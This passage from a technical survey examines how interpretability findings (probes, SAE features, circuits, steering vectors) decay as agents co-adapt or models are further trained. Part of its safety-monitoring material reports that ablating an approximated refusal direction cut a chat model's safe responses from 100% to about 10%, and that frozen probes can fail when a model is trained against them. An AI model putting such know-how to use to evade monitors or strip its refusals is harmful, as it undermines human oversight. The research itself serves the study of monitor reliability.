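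Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* helps explain why the repairs kept failing. Rings differ in size, number of liberties, whether the stones inside are safe, and many other details, which can combine in an enormous number of ways. An adversary usually settles on one or two combinations that work, and its training then does little to push it toward others. Training the Go network on those positions fixes those cases but seems to carry over poorly to the rest, even though a human player sees them all as the same trick.

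A low win rate for an old adversary is therefore weak evidence that the network now handles rings correctly, and normal-looking channels on old positions would also be weak evidence. The same caution applies to language models tested only on attacks they have trained against. In Go, repairing the network against known attacks was fairly easy, but each new adversary showed that the repair had fixed little of the problem.

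## Conventions and messages between partners who learn together

Agents that cooperate can come to depend on each other's habits, though they have no reason to look for each other's weaknesses, as KataGo's adversaries did. A convention is a shared habit that solves a coordination problem with more than one workable solution. Driving on the left, for example, is safe where everyone else does it, but driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did that instead. Agents that learn together often settle on their own conventions, so a researcher who works out what a signal means in one team may have learned little about another team.

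### Two signals, two opposite codes

Suppose a scout can see whether a prize lies to the left or the right, but only a digger can dig for it. The scout sends signal A or B, and both agents earn a point if the digger picks the correct side. Neither signal means anything at the start. Let *p* be the probability that the scout uses the code "A for left, B for right" instead of the reverse, and let *q* be the probability that the digger reads the signals by that code. They succeed with probability

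pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Raising *p* changes this at a rate of 2*q* − 1, and raising *q* changes it at a rate of 2*p* − 1. If *p* starts at 0.52 and *q* at 0.51, both rates are positive, so learning pushes both probabilities towards 1 and A comes to mean left. If they start at 0.48 and 0.49, both fall towards 0 and A comes to mean right. The random starting weights therefore determine which code the team learns.

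Both teams now find the prize every time, so their self-play scores are identical. But a scout from one team always sends a digger from the other to the wrong side, and this failure shows up only in cross-play. If the two codes are equally likely, half of all pairings between separate runs always succeed and half always fail, so the average success rate is 50%, the same as if the digger guessed. With four sides and four signals, two randomly chosen one-to-one codes agree on one side in four, on average.

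*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs in Tiny Hanabi, a toy card game in which one player must signal its hand through its actions. Some runs learned one convention and others learned a second, and players with different conventions miscoordinated. This happens only if the conventions are about equally good. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier version of Tiny Hanabi has a single best policy because its payoffs are uneven, and changes them so that two conventions are equally good.

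### Hanabi and Other-Play

In the full game of Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must play the cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. A player can give a hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with each other. In one failing pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

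The size of the drop depends on the training method. The 12 agents had four different network designs, which probably made their conventions vary more. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, the cross-play score rose to 17.65. One previously published agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked it for its good cross-play.

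Their remedy, Other-Play, shows each agent the game under a random relabelling of the colours. An agent can't learn that blue means "discard" if its partner may see blue as red. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where *J* is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

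Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players earn a reward if they pick the same lever: 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, so two players from separate training runs match about one time in nine. Players trained with Other-Play pick the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

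In Hanabi, Other-Play raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32, or from 17.65 to 22.07 with the extra prediction task. It removes only conventions that depend on the relabelled feature, so one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. In the scout's game, Other-Play could not help, because every code succeeds half the time if A and B may be swapped.

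### The same agent with a different partner

A drop in cross-play performance shows that the agents had a convention but doesn't identify it. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) located conventions in Hanabi. For each card an agent played, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, given the hints and the visible cards. If agents fail much less often than these probabilities predict, their hints probably carry information beyond their literal content.

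One study examined a series of agents trained with off-belief learning. In this method, the level 1 agent learns to take past actions literally, and each later level learns to read more into them. Level 5 agents often played a card immediately after their partner hinted its colour. Given only the literal meaning of the hint, these plays had a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% failed. The partners were evidently using the hint to mean "play this card".

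Fukushima and Puphal then paired a level 5 agent with a level 1 agent, whose hints carry little of this extra meaning. The level 5 agent's weights stayed the same and it kept making such plays, but 13.3% of them failed. The pair averaged 19.33 points, fewer than the 21.09 that the level 1 agent scored with a copy of itself. If a researcher had found a direction in the level 5 network for "my partner wants me to play this card", that direction might well have passed the intervention test, but it would have failed the meaning test because the new partner's hints no longer meant that.

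Separate training runs sometimes produce similar conventions. Level 2 and level 5 agents averaged 22.84 points together across 25 combinations of separately trained networks. Runs at the same level produced mostly the same common conventions but differed in the rare ones. Each level learns to interpret the policy of the level below, which may limit its freedom to develop its own conventions.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked level 5 agents from making certain plays. When the agents couldn't respond to a colour hint immediately, they made many of the same plays a turn later. Blocking eight kinds of play one at a time lowered the score by amounts that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Researchers who disable one circuit and see little change should therefore be careful about calling it unimportant, because the agents may be able to use the same information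 another way.

### Messages with no meaning of their own

Hints in Hanabi have a literal meaning, but *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, September 2026) examines messages that start with none. In one task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle that can't see the goal has to drive to it. The drone can send one of four symbols at each step.

They trained 25 such pairs. Partners from the same run succeeded 98.0% of the time, but across all 600 ordered pairings of different runs, partners succeeded only 14.4% of the time. The best scripted controller without messages succeeded 24.2% of the time.

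Renaming the symbols closed little of the gap between self-play and cross-play, which suggests that the runs differed in more than which symbols they used for the same four meanings. The best single relabelling recovered 17% of the gap, a relabelling that could change with the situation recovered 15%, and a shuffled relabelling, used as a control, recovered 9%. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best relabelling found. The situation-dependent relabelling had very little data for two of its four situations, so the result is good evidence against simple renaming but weaker evidence against a more complicated translation.

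The symbols carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle needed to steer, which may explain why renaming failed. If one team's symbols mostly encode where the goal is and another's mostly encode which way to steer, a four-entry dictionary can't translate between them.

Chauhan and Bera also fitted a decoder to predict the goal's sector from the symbol. Within a run, it was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On symbols from other runs, its accuracy fell to 27.1%, or 41.6% after relabelling, so its small advantage over guessing disappeared.

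This decoder takes messages as input rather than activations. Two networks can represent a concept along different directions and both still play well, but if partners use different codes for their messages, their cooperation fails.

Agents can also fail to find a code. In the scout's game, if the digger ignores the signals, *q* is 0.5 and the scout gains nothing by changing *p*. Chauhan and Bera saw a similar failure when two robot arms had to move an object to a target that only one of them could see. Learned messages gave 56.2% success, barely above the 49.4% without messages, while a hand-written code with the same number of symbols reached 93.6%. Learning from a network that already responded to the hand-written code raised success to 85.7%. Those agents also inherited movement skills and had twice as much training, so starting with a network that already responded to messages may explain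 only part of the gain.

Wu and Xiao's *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (June 2026) found the same kind of mismatch in a smaller task. Two agents each had a private state with three possible values, and each had to act on both states. Each could send one of six tokens or stay silent. A token from the partner it had trained with raised the receiver's probability of the correct state from 33% to 80%. Across 90 pairings of senders and receivers from different runs, the average gain was 0.001, and the gain was negative in 51. Pairs whose codes partly matched by chance gained more.

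Wu and Xiao also fitted probes to the agents' memory. After two rounds of messages, a probe could predict the partner's state with 99.9% accuracy, but they tested it only with the partner the agent had trained with. A token from an unfamiliar partner would often lead the receiver to infer the wrong state, and the probe might then predict that wrong state too. The probe's label should therefore be "the state this agent has inferred" rather than "the partner's state". With a trained partner the two are nearly always the same, so an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish them.

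### How a code can change without a drop in score

Pairing agents from separate runs doesn't show whether a code changes while the same partners keep training. In the scout's game, the code should be stable because any small departure from it lowers the score.

An unused signal makes it easier for a convention to change. Suppose A means left, B means right, and the scout never sends a third signal, C. The digger's response to C doesn't affect the reward, so weight changes made for other reasons may lead it to treat C as left. The scout can then switch from A to C without lowering the reward. A is now unused, and if the digger comes to treat it as right, the scout can start sending A for right. A then means the opposite of what it did at first, even though the team has found every prize throughout.

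A decoder fitted at the start would now be wrong every time the scout sent A, and no one could tell from the team's score. Chauhan and Bera don't report following a settled code through further training to see whether this happens, and neither do Wu and Xiao. Wu and Xiao's agents had six tokens for three states, so their code could have changed in this way.

### Language models that drift apart

A language model starts out using words much as people do, but reinforcement learning can make its usage drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) tested small language models on school maths problems. Each model learned alone, without other agents, and was rewarded only for the correct final answer. The reward did not constrain how the model worded its reasoning, much as the scout's reward did not constrain the meaning of A.

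The experiment used three base models, each trained in five separate runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Each trained model's reasoning was then cut off at various points, and the other models trained the same way from the same base guessed its answer. With Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning models were less legible to each other than the fine-tuned models were, but with Qwen they were more legible.

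Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so training mostly brought out abilities it had, while the other two models had to find new ways of reasoning. Three small models provide only a limited test of this explanation. The fine-tuned runs had also all imitated the same solutions, so similar writing is to be expected from them. The comparison suggests that sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that one model can follow another's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reinforcement-learning runs understood each other less well after training than before.

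Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work that is closer to co-adaptation. In 2020, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained older kinds of language models to play referential games together and found that the meanings of words shifted.

### Probes for what a partner will do

A probe that seems to decode a partner's intentions may have learned only which goal that partner usually chooses. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. In one run, one of the agents ended up at the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a decoder could predict its goal almost perfectly by always choosing that landmark.

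To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the agents' roles during training. A linear decoder trained on one agent's activations predicted with 50–70% accuracy where another agent would finish, compared with 33% by chance. It also did better than a decoder trained on the raw observations, which suggests the network had made the information easier to decode.

In a separate test of the unshuffled agents, Matiisen and colleagues replaced two partners with scripted ones that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent that strongly favoured one landmark completed the task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in 5% or fewer when it wasn't. They did not test the decoder with these new partners.

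The 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, by calvinkcao, probed two agents that had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. The probe's F1 score for predicting the partner's corridor (1 is perfect) rose from 0.344, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. By then the partner's position may have given its choice away, and the post gives no score for a probe on the raw observations, which would help check this. Adding the probe's direction to the activations slightly shifted the agent's next action but didn't change its route. The partner stayed the same throughout, and because the two agents shared weights, the probe may have picked up the agent's knowledge of its own habits.

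The best evidence that agents can represent an unfamiliar partner comes from *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025). In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent makes soup with a partner and can choose the partner's task. Partners differed in how quickly they could do each task. During an episode, linear probes on the agent's memory became better at predicting the speeds of partners that, according to the paper, the agent had not met in training. The probes were most accurate when the agent had trained with varied partners, and much less accurate when the agent had no control over the partner's task.

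These probes were fitted on episodes with the new partners, so probes fitted on the training partners and then frozen might not have worked. Each partner also followed a fixed policy, so the agent adapted to a variety of partners, but none of them were learning.

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) built concepts into the network instead of searching for them afterwards. A concept bottleneck policy first estimates quantities that people have named, such as a teammate's position or orientation, and then chooses an action from those estimates. Researchers can change one estimate and measure the effect on the team's performance.

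When Grupen intervened on coordinating agents' estimates of their teammates, performance fell, and the estimates of each other's orientation mattered a great deal. The same method could identify teams whose members acted independently. In a game of capture the flag, it showed that one agent was defending and another attacking. The agents evidently used their information about teammates, but the intervention changes only an agent's estimate of its teammate, not the teammate itself.

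A bottleneck could also make monitoring easier, because training ties each concept to a known place in the network. But it can't hold constant how much the agent relies on each concept. An agent that relies on its teammate's orientation, for example, may do so because it has learned that this particular teammate always looks where it is about to go.

### Which findings a new partner puts at risk

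| Study | Evidence | Did the partner change? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Scores and responses to hints | Yes, to agents from other runs |
| Fukushima and Puphal | Plays compared with their literal risk | Yes, to agents of other levels |
| Chauhan and Bera | Success and decoded messages | Yes, to agents from other runs |
| Wu and Xiao | Value of messages; probes of memory | For the messages, but not for the probes |
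| Matiisen and colleagues | Success; decoded activations | For success, but not for the decoder |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Probes of memory | Yes, but with probes fitted to the new episodes |
| calvinkcao | Probes and an intervention | No |
| Grupen | Interventions on concepts | The interventions changed only the agent's estimates |

The studies that changed the partner mostly measured play or messages, and most studies that looked inside the network kept the same partner or fitted new probes. Still, they give good reason to expect some findings to be more fragile than others. A new partner would not change the correct label for facts about a chessboard, the private state that Wu and Xiao's agents remembered, or the literal content of a Hanabi hint. Claims about what a signal means or what a partner will do are the most fragile, because a new partner can make them false even when the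 agent's network stays the same.

A partner's speed probably falls in between. It varies between partners, but an agent can work it out by watching each one. A code is harder to work out this way if the agent has met only one, which is a reason to train with varied partners. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope, 2021) reports that randomising the communication channel during training improved communication with strangers.

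Another solution, which human Hanabi players use, is to write conventions down. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) gives the same written convention to coding agents that separately write Hanabi policies, and judges each policy by how well it plays with the others. An auditor could also compare the agents' signals with the written convention, although someone would still have to certify that the agents use the terms as written.

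## How further training changes features, circuits and steering directions

Training can change a language model's weights a great deal even without an opponent or partner. Developers usually pre-train a model to predict text, then train it further on conversations, maths problems or examples of safe behaviour. Researchers have tracked how this further training affects features, circuits and steering directions more closely than they have tracked such changes in agents that learn together. Their results give a baseline for how quickly findings go out of date when only the model is learning.

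### Following features through reinforcement learning

Feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another trained separately, so checkpoints are hard to compare if each has its own SAE. To avoid this, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE per layer on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints together, then ran every checkpoint's activations through these fixed SAEs. The model was the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the main run was 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. At layer 27, near the output, the SAE described each activation with 32 features from a dictionary of 12,288.

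Du and colleagues measured how much the active features changed by dividing the number active in both the original model and a later checkpoint by the number active in either. This overlap fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, which they describe as a turnover of about 28%. But the measure counts each replacement twice, once for the feature that dropped out and once for the one that came in. If the two sets are the same size and a share *p* of the original features stays active, then p/(2 − p) = 0.716. That makes *p* about 83%, so only about 17% of the original features dropped out.

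The SAE also reconstructed the activations almost as well at the end as at the start. The share of their variance that it failed to explain rose from 52.1% to 53.9%. But the SAE missed more than half of the variance even in the original model, and any drift in that half would not show up in the overlap. The small rise also offers an auditor limited reassurance, because this SAE's training data included activations from the later checkpoints, which an auditor fitting an SAE before further training would not have.

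Features drifted more in the later layers. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The trend is more informative than the sizes, because each layer had its own SAE and Du and colleagues elsewhere list changes of up to 0.81 for single features. The trend also fits what the features seemed to represent. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in the problems. Much of the training had taught the model to use the answer format that earned the reward. A probe that detects the subject of a problem from an early layer might therefore stay accurate through more training than one that detects the answer's format from a late layer, although nobody tested this.

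Four reinforcement-learning algorithms moved the features in broadly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.42 between their patterns of drift. This suggests that the task partly determines which features move, but the correlation is too weak to predict how any one feature will move.

### Old dictionaries on new models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models (pre-trained only) and then applied them unchanged to the chat versions, as an auditor would have to. Switching from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the new inputs contributed more to the error than the new weights. The SAEs degraded very little on the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models'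 pre-training data.

The old dictionary could still describe the chat models' activations, but often with different features than for the base models. Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which base and chat activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total, and found that the overlap between active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. Because this comparison leaves out the tokens whose activations changed least, it can't show that chat training causes more drift than Du and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

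This matters for safety behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's list.

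A researcher who listed the "harmful request" features before chat training would have missed most of the ones that controlled refusal afterwards, even though the dictionary already contained them. But some of the difference between the base and chat models' lists may come from the prompts. The chat model received requests in its usual chat format and the base model in a plainer one, and the researchers read the activations at a different token in each.

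Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations can look stable while their SAE features change a lot. Chopra trained separate copies of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate examples of four tasks, and compared each copy with the original through an SAE that Google had trained on the original. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 examples of it, the average cosine similarities (1 means that two vectors point the same way) were as follows:

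| Layer | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28, apart, so the difference between them is more than a quarter as long as either vector. SAE features have thresholds, so even a small shift can switch off a feature that was barely active. Comparing only the raw activations could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that an old SAE analysis was still safe to use.

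Chopra treats every change in the SAE's output as a change in what the model represents. But some of the drift may come from the SAE fitting the new activations less well. Reporting the reconstruction error at each checkpoint, as Du and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these two causes.

### Whether an active feature keeps its meaning

In a fixed dictionary, each entry's direction stays the same, but the model may no longer use that direction for the same thing after further training.

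Chopra took feature descriptions written for the original model from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, and had a language model sort them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety. In layer 22, four of the ten features that the sentence task disturbed most had labels to do with code, although the task involved no code. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. This is possible, but ten features is a small sample, and the labels may be too narrow. A feature labelled "code" because it was active on program text might respond to any rigid format, including that of the training examples.

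Chopra suggests that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because the same analysis counted 30 disturbed features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the method looked up ten features for each unusual direction of change, so those counts represent only three directions and one. The cosine similarities suggest that layer 22 changed more. After safety training, its SAE features had a similarity of 0.707 with the original, compared with 0.898 in layer 7. The similarities are a better guide than the counts for choosing where to place a safety monitor.

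The refusal features raise a similar problem. Galichin and colleagues interpret them as existing concepts that the chat model reuses. But researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and these features became active on different text. A feature may have represented "something a person should not do" all along, with the chat model starting to apply it to requests, or the model may have taken over a direction that used to represent something else. The interventions show that the features influence refusal in the chat model, but not which explanation is correct.

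None of the three studies tested whether old labels remained accurate, and a feature could be active at every checkpoint even if its old label no longer described it. To test a label, a researcher could collect the passages that most activate the feature at an early and a late checkpoint, then ask people to describe each set without seeing the old label. Checking how well the old label predicts the feature's activity on new text would also help.

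### Circuits that keep their algorithm but change their parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through the pre-training of the Pythia models, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Its most detailed example is a task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

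The circuit for this task works in three steps. Some attention heads detect that one name has appeared twice, others use this to direct attention away from the repeated name, and a last group raises the probability of the remaining name or lowers that of the repeated one. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model stayed good at the task.

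Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint and measured how much each step contributed to the model's performance. All three steps stayed important once the circuit had formed, with scores generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The model therefore kept the same algorithm even though some of the heads carrying it out changed, which resembles the result with a refitted probe. A monitor attached to that one copying head would have stopped working even though a description of the three steps would have stayed accurate.

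The tasks were simple enough for small models to solve, so there may be few good algorithms for them. A harder task might allow several, and Tigges and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for such tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, seem at first to contradict this. At ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, they identified the 10% of components that mattered most for each of 500 examples of a task. They then calculated "reuse", the share of these components that were in the top 10% for at least 95% of the examples. Reuse peaked at 44% to 67%, depending on the task, within the first 32 billion tokens of pre-training. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and was at most 26% on every task for the rest of the main stage of training.

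The two findings can both be true because reuse compares different examples at one checkpoint, whereas persistence compares different checkpoints. Suppose the only component that matters is the head that copies the name, and that training goes through three stages:

| Stage | Head that copies the name | Reuse across examples | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, for every prompt | 100% | Copy the other name |
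| 2 | A for half the prompts, B for the rest | 0% | Copy the other name |
| 3 | C, for every prompt | 100% | Copy the other name |

Between stages 1 and 2, reuse collapses because neither head is important in 95% of the examples, although head A still performs part of its original function. By stage 3, reuse is perfect again, but none of the original heads remains. A high reuse score therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit will last, and the score can fall even when the algorithm hasn't changed.

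High reuse early in training may not reflect a shared algorithm. OLMo's accuracy was close to chance on most of the tasks for most of its pre-training, so the common core may have consisted of components that the model needs for any text, and these might persist for a long time for that reason alone. In five finished models, Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's circuit hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit did.

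The choice of method also affects how much change researchers measure. With the method behind the 0.7-point result, which Tigges and colleagues also used, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. When Li and Subramani applied that method and a second one to the same task, the overlap was 0.23. If one team studies a model with the first method and another studies it three months later with the second, most of the apparent change in its circuits could come from the difference in methods.

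OLMo's final stage of training is weak evidence that new data can matter more than a long stretch of the same training. For the name task, from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage at about 4 trillion, disabling a larger version of the circuit did more harm than disabling random components, by 50–70% of the model's accuracy. After a final stage of only about 51 billion tokens of specially chosen data, that difference fell to 9–13%. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that the amount of training since a finding was made may not be enough to judge how outdated the finding is.

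Fine-tuning can also change how components are connected. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic and other maths tasks that the models initially did badly. The circuits kept most of their components, but their connections changed two to three times as much as their components, relative to the starting number of each. Earlier studies by Prakash and colleagues and by Chhabra and colleagues had found that fine-tuning mostly added components to existing circuits. Wang and colleagues think the results differ because those studies used tasks the models could already do, or general training data, which required less reorganisation. If so, a list of the components involved in a skill should stay accurate for longer than a diagram of how information flows between them, especially while the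 model is still learning the skill.

The changes also shrank from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy improved, which is expected when the correct answers never change.

### Steering directions and their strength

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) tested whether the same SAE feature can steer a model after different amounts of fine-tuning. They trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to answer factual questions. They used seven versions of the training data, with different proportions of facts the model didn't already know. Learning many unknown facts made the models worse at recalling others. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of the evaluation questions correctly after training only on facts it already knew, and 17.8% after training only on unknown ones.

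Researchers looked for SAE features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the proportion of unknown facts in the training data increased, then added or subtracted each feature's direction to see whether accuracy recovered. Adjusting the best single feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. Across the three models, the version trained on known facts could also recall 72–87% of the facts that the best features recovered, so much of the lost knowledge was evidently still in the network.

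Dimakopoulos and colleagues then tried the best features on models that had trained for less time. Steering improved accuracy in all but one case, and the gains grew with longer training. But they chose a new steering strength for every checkpoint, whereas the intervention test in the first section keeps both the vector and its strength fixed. The result therefore shows only that the direction stayed useful.

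The checkpoints also made the test easier in two ways. First, they were the final models from separate training runs of different lengths, all starting from the same base model, so the directions may have carried over because of what the models inherited from it. Second, the researchers chose the features on the models that had trained longest and tested them on models that had trained less. An auditor has to do the reverse, choosing a direction now and relying on it after further training.

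The steering strength may need refitting because training can change the model's usual activation. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever its activation along some direction is above zero, and that activation is normally −1. Adding 2 produces the answer. If training moves the usual activation to −3, adding 2 no longer works, but adding 4 does. The direction and threshold stay the same, unlike in the rotation and shift examples from the first section.

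Making the vector very strong in advance doesn't solve this, because too much steering damages the model. Du and colleagues added the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened to the original model, at several strengths:

| Steering strength | Answers in the required format | Correct answers in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 33% |
| 15 | 47% | 20% |
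| 20 | 3% | 1% |

At a strength of 10, the steered model resembled the model trained with reinforcement learning, which used the required format 53% of the time and was correct 31% of the time. At a strength of 20, the steered model was almost useless. An old steering vector could therefore go from helpful to harmful if further training changes the best strength even moderately.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction explains the original change, because steering can improve recall without simply undoing what training did. In Dimakopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the steering strengths that worked best often pushed a feature far beyond its level in the model that still recalled the facts. Llama's largest gain came from suppressing a feature that had already become less active as recall got worse.

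Some findings can't be turned into a steering vector. Du and colleagues identified a group of features that a model trained with reinforcement learning used for arithmetic. Disabling them cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 36% to 24%. Adding the features' directions to the original model did not reproduce the benefits of the training. Holding the features at a chosen level worked better but raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from the training. The trained model kept these features active during an answer, whereas they faded in the original model. A steering vector might therefore fail on an earlier or later checkpoint even though the features behind it still matter.

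### What a moving opponent could change

In all these studies, the training target stayed fixed unless the developers changed it. The answer to a maths problem stays the same as the model improves, but an opponent may respond to each improvement with a new strategy. Drift could therefore be faster in agents that learn together than these studies measured.

Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, and the other 14% was spread over the remaining 550. The average rate in the first 50 steps was nearly 70 times the rate afterwards. A researcher who measured only the later steps would conclude that the features were almost stable. If a new opponent strategy then started another fast period, the researcher would have greatly underestimated how quickly the features could change.

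The training schedule also contributed to the slowdown. Du and colleagues found that the model's improvement had levelled off because the learning rate was falling. AlphaZero's learning rate also fell during training. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%. Agents whose learning rate stays high may not slow down like this.

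The rates could also be too high. Turning a base model into a chat model is a large, one-time change, whereas adapting to a new opponent strategy may require only a small adjustment. Chopra's models were each trained on a single narrow task, but an agent that meets many kinds of opponent may have to preserve a wider range of features, especially if it trains against an opponent archive.

Cycling could increase or reduce the total drift. Suppose the network's representation moves a distance *D* each time the opponent changes strategy. If every move is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the distance from the starting point after *n* moves is √n × *D*, or 3*D* after nine moves. If the opponent alternates between two strategies and the representation moves back and forth with it, the distance never exceeds *D*.

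These rates are hard to convert into a schedule for checking real agents because the studies count training in steps, tokens or examples, and a round of self-play could contain almost any number of each. The studies also leave out some kinds of training that can stop a finding from holding. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a frozen probe can fail when developers train a model against it.

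Using the proposer and solver from the first section, researchers could train one solver on a fixed set of maths problems and another on problems from a proposer that keeps learning. They could then run both solvers' activations through an SAE fitted only to the original model, but would need to measure the overlap in features every few training steps. If features change quickly after each shift in the proposer's problems and then settle, a check at the end of training could miss most of the change.

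## Reading language models that play and train with others

A language model that trains by playing games with other agents leaves a long written record of its messages, moves and reasoning. Researchers can look for changes in that record or inside the model, and the two kinds of evidence can conflict.

### Diplomacy records read by another model

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them while competing for territory. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the large language model Qwen3-235B as it learned the game through reinforcement learning. They collected 6,400 game records from two training runs of 25 batches each. The model kept improving in one run and levelled off in the other.

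The researchers ran the records through a different model, Gemma 3, instead of examining Qwen's activations, and used an SAE that Google had already trained on Gemma. Neither Gemma nor the SAE changed during the study. The SAE had about 262,000 features, and the researchers looked for ones whose activity on Qwen's writing rose or fell as Qwen trained. Most of this analysis used 900 records from the successful run.

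Many features were too narrow to reveal much alone, so a language model described each promising feature, rated how much it revealed about the player's behaviour, and grouped the more interesting ones. One group combined features for words such as "empire" with features for royal titles. Together they showed that Qwen increasingly played the part of an emperor.

Yan and colleagues tested the groups by giving language-model judges two short excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asking which came later. The judges answered once without a description of the behaviour and once with one. The description significantly improved accuracy for 26 of the 29 groups (90%) and 9 of 20 single features. Accuracy also improved significantly with 3 of 14 descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games.

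The researchers picked one excerpt in each pair because the feature was active in it, which could make the task easier. But a check on features with randomly chosen excerpts gave a similar average gain, 7 percentage points instead of 8. The excerpts also came from the same run in which the researchers had found the features, which is a more serious limit. The 90% figure is good evidence that the groups describe real changes in that run, but another run might change differently.

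Yan and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, three developers of the game environment rated descriptions without knowing which method had produced them. The summary-based descriptions averaged 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness, the feature groups 0.85 and the single features 0.63. In the second, 32 volunteers tried to pick the later excerpt with and without a description. Accuracy was higher with only one of the six summary-based descriptions, despite the developers' high ratings for that kind, and with 7 of the 12 feature groups tested.

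The second study is noisy because its 277 responses covered 18 descriptions, or about 15 each. The reported changes are all measured against the same overall accuracy of 48%, so some descriptions may look good only because their excerpts were easier. Short excerpts may also have put the summary-based descriptions at a disadvantage, since many of them concern behaviour over a whole game. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge a description by how useful it sounds to experts.

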